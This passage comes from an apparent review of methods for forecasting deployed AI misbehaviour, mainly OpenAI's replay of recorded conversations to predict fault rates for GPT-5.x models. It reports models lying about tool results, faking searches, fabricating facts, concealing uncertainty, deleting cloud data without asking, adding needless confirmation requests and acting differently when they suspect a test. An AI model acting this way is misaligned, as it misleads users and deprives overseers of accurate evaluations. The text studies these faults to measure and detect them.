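Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared critique refinement with longer, branching audits that used a similar amount of computing power. The most concerning branches showed worse behaviour than the refined audits but looked less realistic. Longer audits are therefore better for finding any sign of misbehaviour, but realism matters more when an auditor suspects that the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

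Short, plain prompts make good matched pairs but often look like tests. A long simulated project looks more natural but is hard to match if an auditor writes a new one each time. The researcher can keep one realistic scenario fixed and make both versions from it. Before collecting replies, they should use a detector to check whether each version looks like a test. If it classifies one as a test in 90% of trials and the other in 60%, they should rewrite the pair.

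Using real material can make a test more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite *LURE*, a method by Ivanov and Africa that replays a recorded agent session and adds the test request at the end. The researcher can then change only that request, although it may still seem out of place after an hour of ordinary work.

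## Predicting deployed behaviour from recorded conversations

Deployment simulation replays recorded conversations without adding anything to them, which keeps them looking as natural as possible. A developer takes conversations between users and an existing model, removes the old model's reply at a random point and generates a new one with a model it has not yet released. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the developer can use the share of bad replies to forecast how often users will get them after the release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the main test of this method in June 2026.

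### How the simulation works

1. **Sample the openings.** The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each message and everything before it, and deletes everything after it.
2. **Generate the next reply.** The new model answers each opening once, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Search for new faults.** An automated audit reads the replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
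4. **Freeze the graders.** The developer adds any new faults to its list and fixes the instructions that a judge model will use for each one.
5. **Forecast the prevalence.** The share of simulated replies that the judge flags is the forecast for that fault.
6. **Check after release.** The same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The method keeps one part of stimulus control, repeatable inputs, because the developer can give the same recorded openings to any number of models. But nobody has varied the openings deliberately, for example by making half the users sound lonely or claim to be professors, so a simulation may show that hateful replies have doubled without showing which feature of the conversations is responsible. To find out, a researcher would need two versions of each opening, as in the experiments on real conversations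 described earlier.

A forecast made this way depends on users bringing the new model much the same conversations as they brought the old one, and on the new model behaving in the simulation as it does in the product.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

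Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covered only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

In the nine categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 release. For the other nine, the researchers made the predictions after the outcomes were already available.

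The difficult prompts did somewhat better than 54% suggests. They produced no extremist replies from any model, so they predicted no direction for extremism, and the study counts all three ties as errors. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. The ties are still failures, since a test that always gives zero cannot detect an increase. But the simulated extremism rates were only about one per 100,000 replies, so the simulation's extremism predictions also depended on a handful of cases.

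The forecasts also tracked the size of the rates, with a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

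These two figures are little help in judging whether the simulation adds anything, because some faults are always far more common than others. In the published results for GPT-5.4, concealed uncertainty occurred over 50 times as often as mental-health failures did in the previous model, and any forecast that gets such differences right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 times for both.

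### Where the forecasts failed

Contrary to the researchers' registered prediction, the simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

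A few common faults largely determine that average. The table gives rates, in cases per 100,000 replies, for the four categories that counted most in the simulation's favour and the four that counted most against it.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
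| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mentioning an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, and nobody could have predicted it from GPT-5.2's rate alone.

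The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate was also more than triple GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but a developer comparing that rate with the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

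Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the unchanged-rate assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The comparison across those 11 favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that factor. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell before the release which categories will have them.

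The history of the registration also weakens the result. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

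| Forecasts | Better than unchanged rates? | Better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release therefore supported neither claim at the usual 5% level. The researchers say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, since they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The advantage over difficult prompts is plausible, but testing it requires another release.

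### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment?

A forecast can go wrong because users change what they ask or because the simulation differs from the product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4→5.2) is the rate on GPT-5.2's openings, r(5.4→5.4) the rate on its own and r(5.4) the real rate, then

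forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first bracket compares the same model in the same simulated environment on different conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to conversations from the same period, so it measures how faithful the simulated environment is.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed conversations could therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must explain a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect this happened because they generated replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

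This is encouraging, because repairing software is easier than predicting what users will do. But the error from changes in conversations and the error from the simulated environment can cancel. If new conversations doubled the rate of some fault and the simulated environment also doubled it, the forecast would be right only by coincidence, and repairing the environment would make the forecast worse.

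Changes in users' conversations may also matter more in future. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products a few months apart, but a new tool or a much more capable model could bring requests that no old conversation contains. The rates of most faults also varied from week to week while one model was in use, often by more than they changed between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. The researchers took GPT-5.2's conversation openings from about seven weeks ending in January 2026, and now think more recent ones might have worked better.

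The full decomposition requires conversations with the new model, so a developer can do it only after the release. Before then, the developer can run the old model on that model's own recorded conversations and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported the results in GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report published with the model. The simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but not several of the others.

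OpenAI also now simulates both the old and the new model and reports the difference, which removes any error that affects both equally. Using this method, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI flagged changes at the 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of its flagged changes could easily be due to chance.

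### Simulating the tools

An agent's next step may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and websites. The recorded conversation contains the old model's calls and their results, but the new model may make different calls. The developer often can't restore every outside system to its earlier state. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

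Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the results of the tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff used Codex, its coding agent. The sessions came from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was the new model. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original session lets the simulator return the recorded result when the new model makes the same call. It also preserves failures such as a lost connection, which often lead agents to misbehave.
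- A copy of the code as it stood at the time lets the simulator run many commands for real.
- A database of tool calls and results from other sessions shows it what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what a request would have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

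This is a large improvement, but 49.5% shows only that one judge could not tell the difference. That judge, GPT-5.4, was also the model behind the tool simulator, so it may have missed flaws in its own output. The researchers tried to make the test hard by alternately improving the judge's prompt and the simulator's over eight rounds. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

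A simulation's realism also matters less than whether its rates of misbehaviour are accurate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the original sessions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is one successful check on agents, but few details have been published. In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview.

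An unrealistic tool environment can hide behaviour as well as cause it. In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter notes that models often start to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. The commenter suggests that GPT-5.2 mentioned tests less often in simulated conversations than in real ones because the simulation did not reproduce tool failures.

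### What zero cases can rule out

Simulation is weakest for rare faults. Suppose the graders find no cases in *n* replies. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a behaviour appears in none of 100,000 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 0.003%. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce 3,000 cases daily.

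A few cases are only slightly more informative than none. One case in 100,000 replies is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. Using the formula from the first section, a developer would need about 2.4 million replies from each model to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000 with 80% power. A forecast that a very rare fault will double therefore deserves little trust, even when the simulated environment is perfect.

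The bound also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.006%.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including. They suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then reweighting the results, as in the example of hard and easy prompts in the first section. This would not help with a danger that arises only from abilities the old model lacked, because no recorded conversation requires them.

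Searching for faults that nobody has listed requires more cases. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample. The calculation assumes the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times, which the researchers did not test. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common fault the researchers already knew about, before GPT-5.1 came out.

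### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The resulting forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

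These results are good for conversations two to three years old, but a tool that picks the better model less than two times in three is a weak basis for choosing between models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original chats could not have contained it.

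The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are agentic. They say the 37 is based on raw errors, so a few categories with almost no cases may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic categories, so the forecasts do seem to be worse for them.

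This is also to be expected from the data. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few resembled a long coding session.

Outside evaluators face two further obstacles. They usually can't read the model's full chain of thought, which some of OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the chain of thought raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with the product's full safety systems. Outsiders using the API may get different replies, as the comparisons of apps and APIs showed, so their average error would probably be larger than the factor of 2.44 reported.

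### Why the rankings agree with Petri's

Researchers can use WildChat to compare different companies' models, because its conversation openings are public and can be given to any model. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4, which was given no list of faults to look for, then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings correlated at 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

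Such close agreement is surprising, because Petri generates long, high-stakes scenarios, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Behaviour in ordinary chats may reflect a model's general level of safety, which also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement provides little information about deception or sabotage.

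Researchers could test this by ranking the models on Petri's high-stakes dimensions alone. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, the second explanation would be better. They should also compare models released at about the same time. Newer models have tended to score better on both tests, so the rankings could agree mainly because both order the models by age.

The comparison also has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll inferred the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. They acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing that judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so the two judges could share the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better control.

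### What the check after release leaves open

The same graders score the simulated and the real replies, which makes the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half the cases in both sets, the forecast can match the outcome even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, though it says the one for fabricated facts has lower precision. An outside group could check the graders by having human raters or another company's model grade a sample of the same replies.

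Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and anything with an attached file. They applied these filters to both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the results show only how well the method predicts behaviour in that part of ChatGPT's traffic. People may save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, where the rates of the predicted behaviours could be quite different.

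The simulation generates only one reply, after a conversation that the old model helped to write. The invented model described earlier endorses a false claim 10% of the time, or 80% if it endorsed one on the previous turn, and so reaches 32% by the tenth turn. If a new model raised the first figure to 20% and left the second at 80%, it would reach 50% by the tenth turn in real use. A simulation that starts from the old model's first nine turns would forecast only 39%, because the old model is less likely to have endorsed a false claim on the ninth turn.

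This effect seems to have been modest in OpenAI's data. It is included in the error from changed conversations, since GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies, and that error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Neither result covers long sessions with agents, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

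Simulating more turns requires a simulated user who reacts to the new model. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests such users on recorded coding sessions. It compares a simulator's replies with the real user's, one at a time and three in a row. It then replays each session with two agents, one that repeats the actions the real user objected to and one that avoids them, and checks whether the simulated user's reactions favour the second. A simulator that passed these tests could extend a replay beyond one reply, but the study does not test OpenAI's forecasts.

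No group outside OpenAI appears to have done so yet. Other developers could try the method on their own logs, and an outside auditor could hold a developer's forecasts until the outcomes were known. Even OpenAI has not checked every forecast it has made. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcomes.
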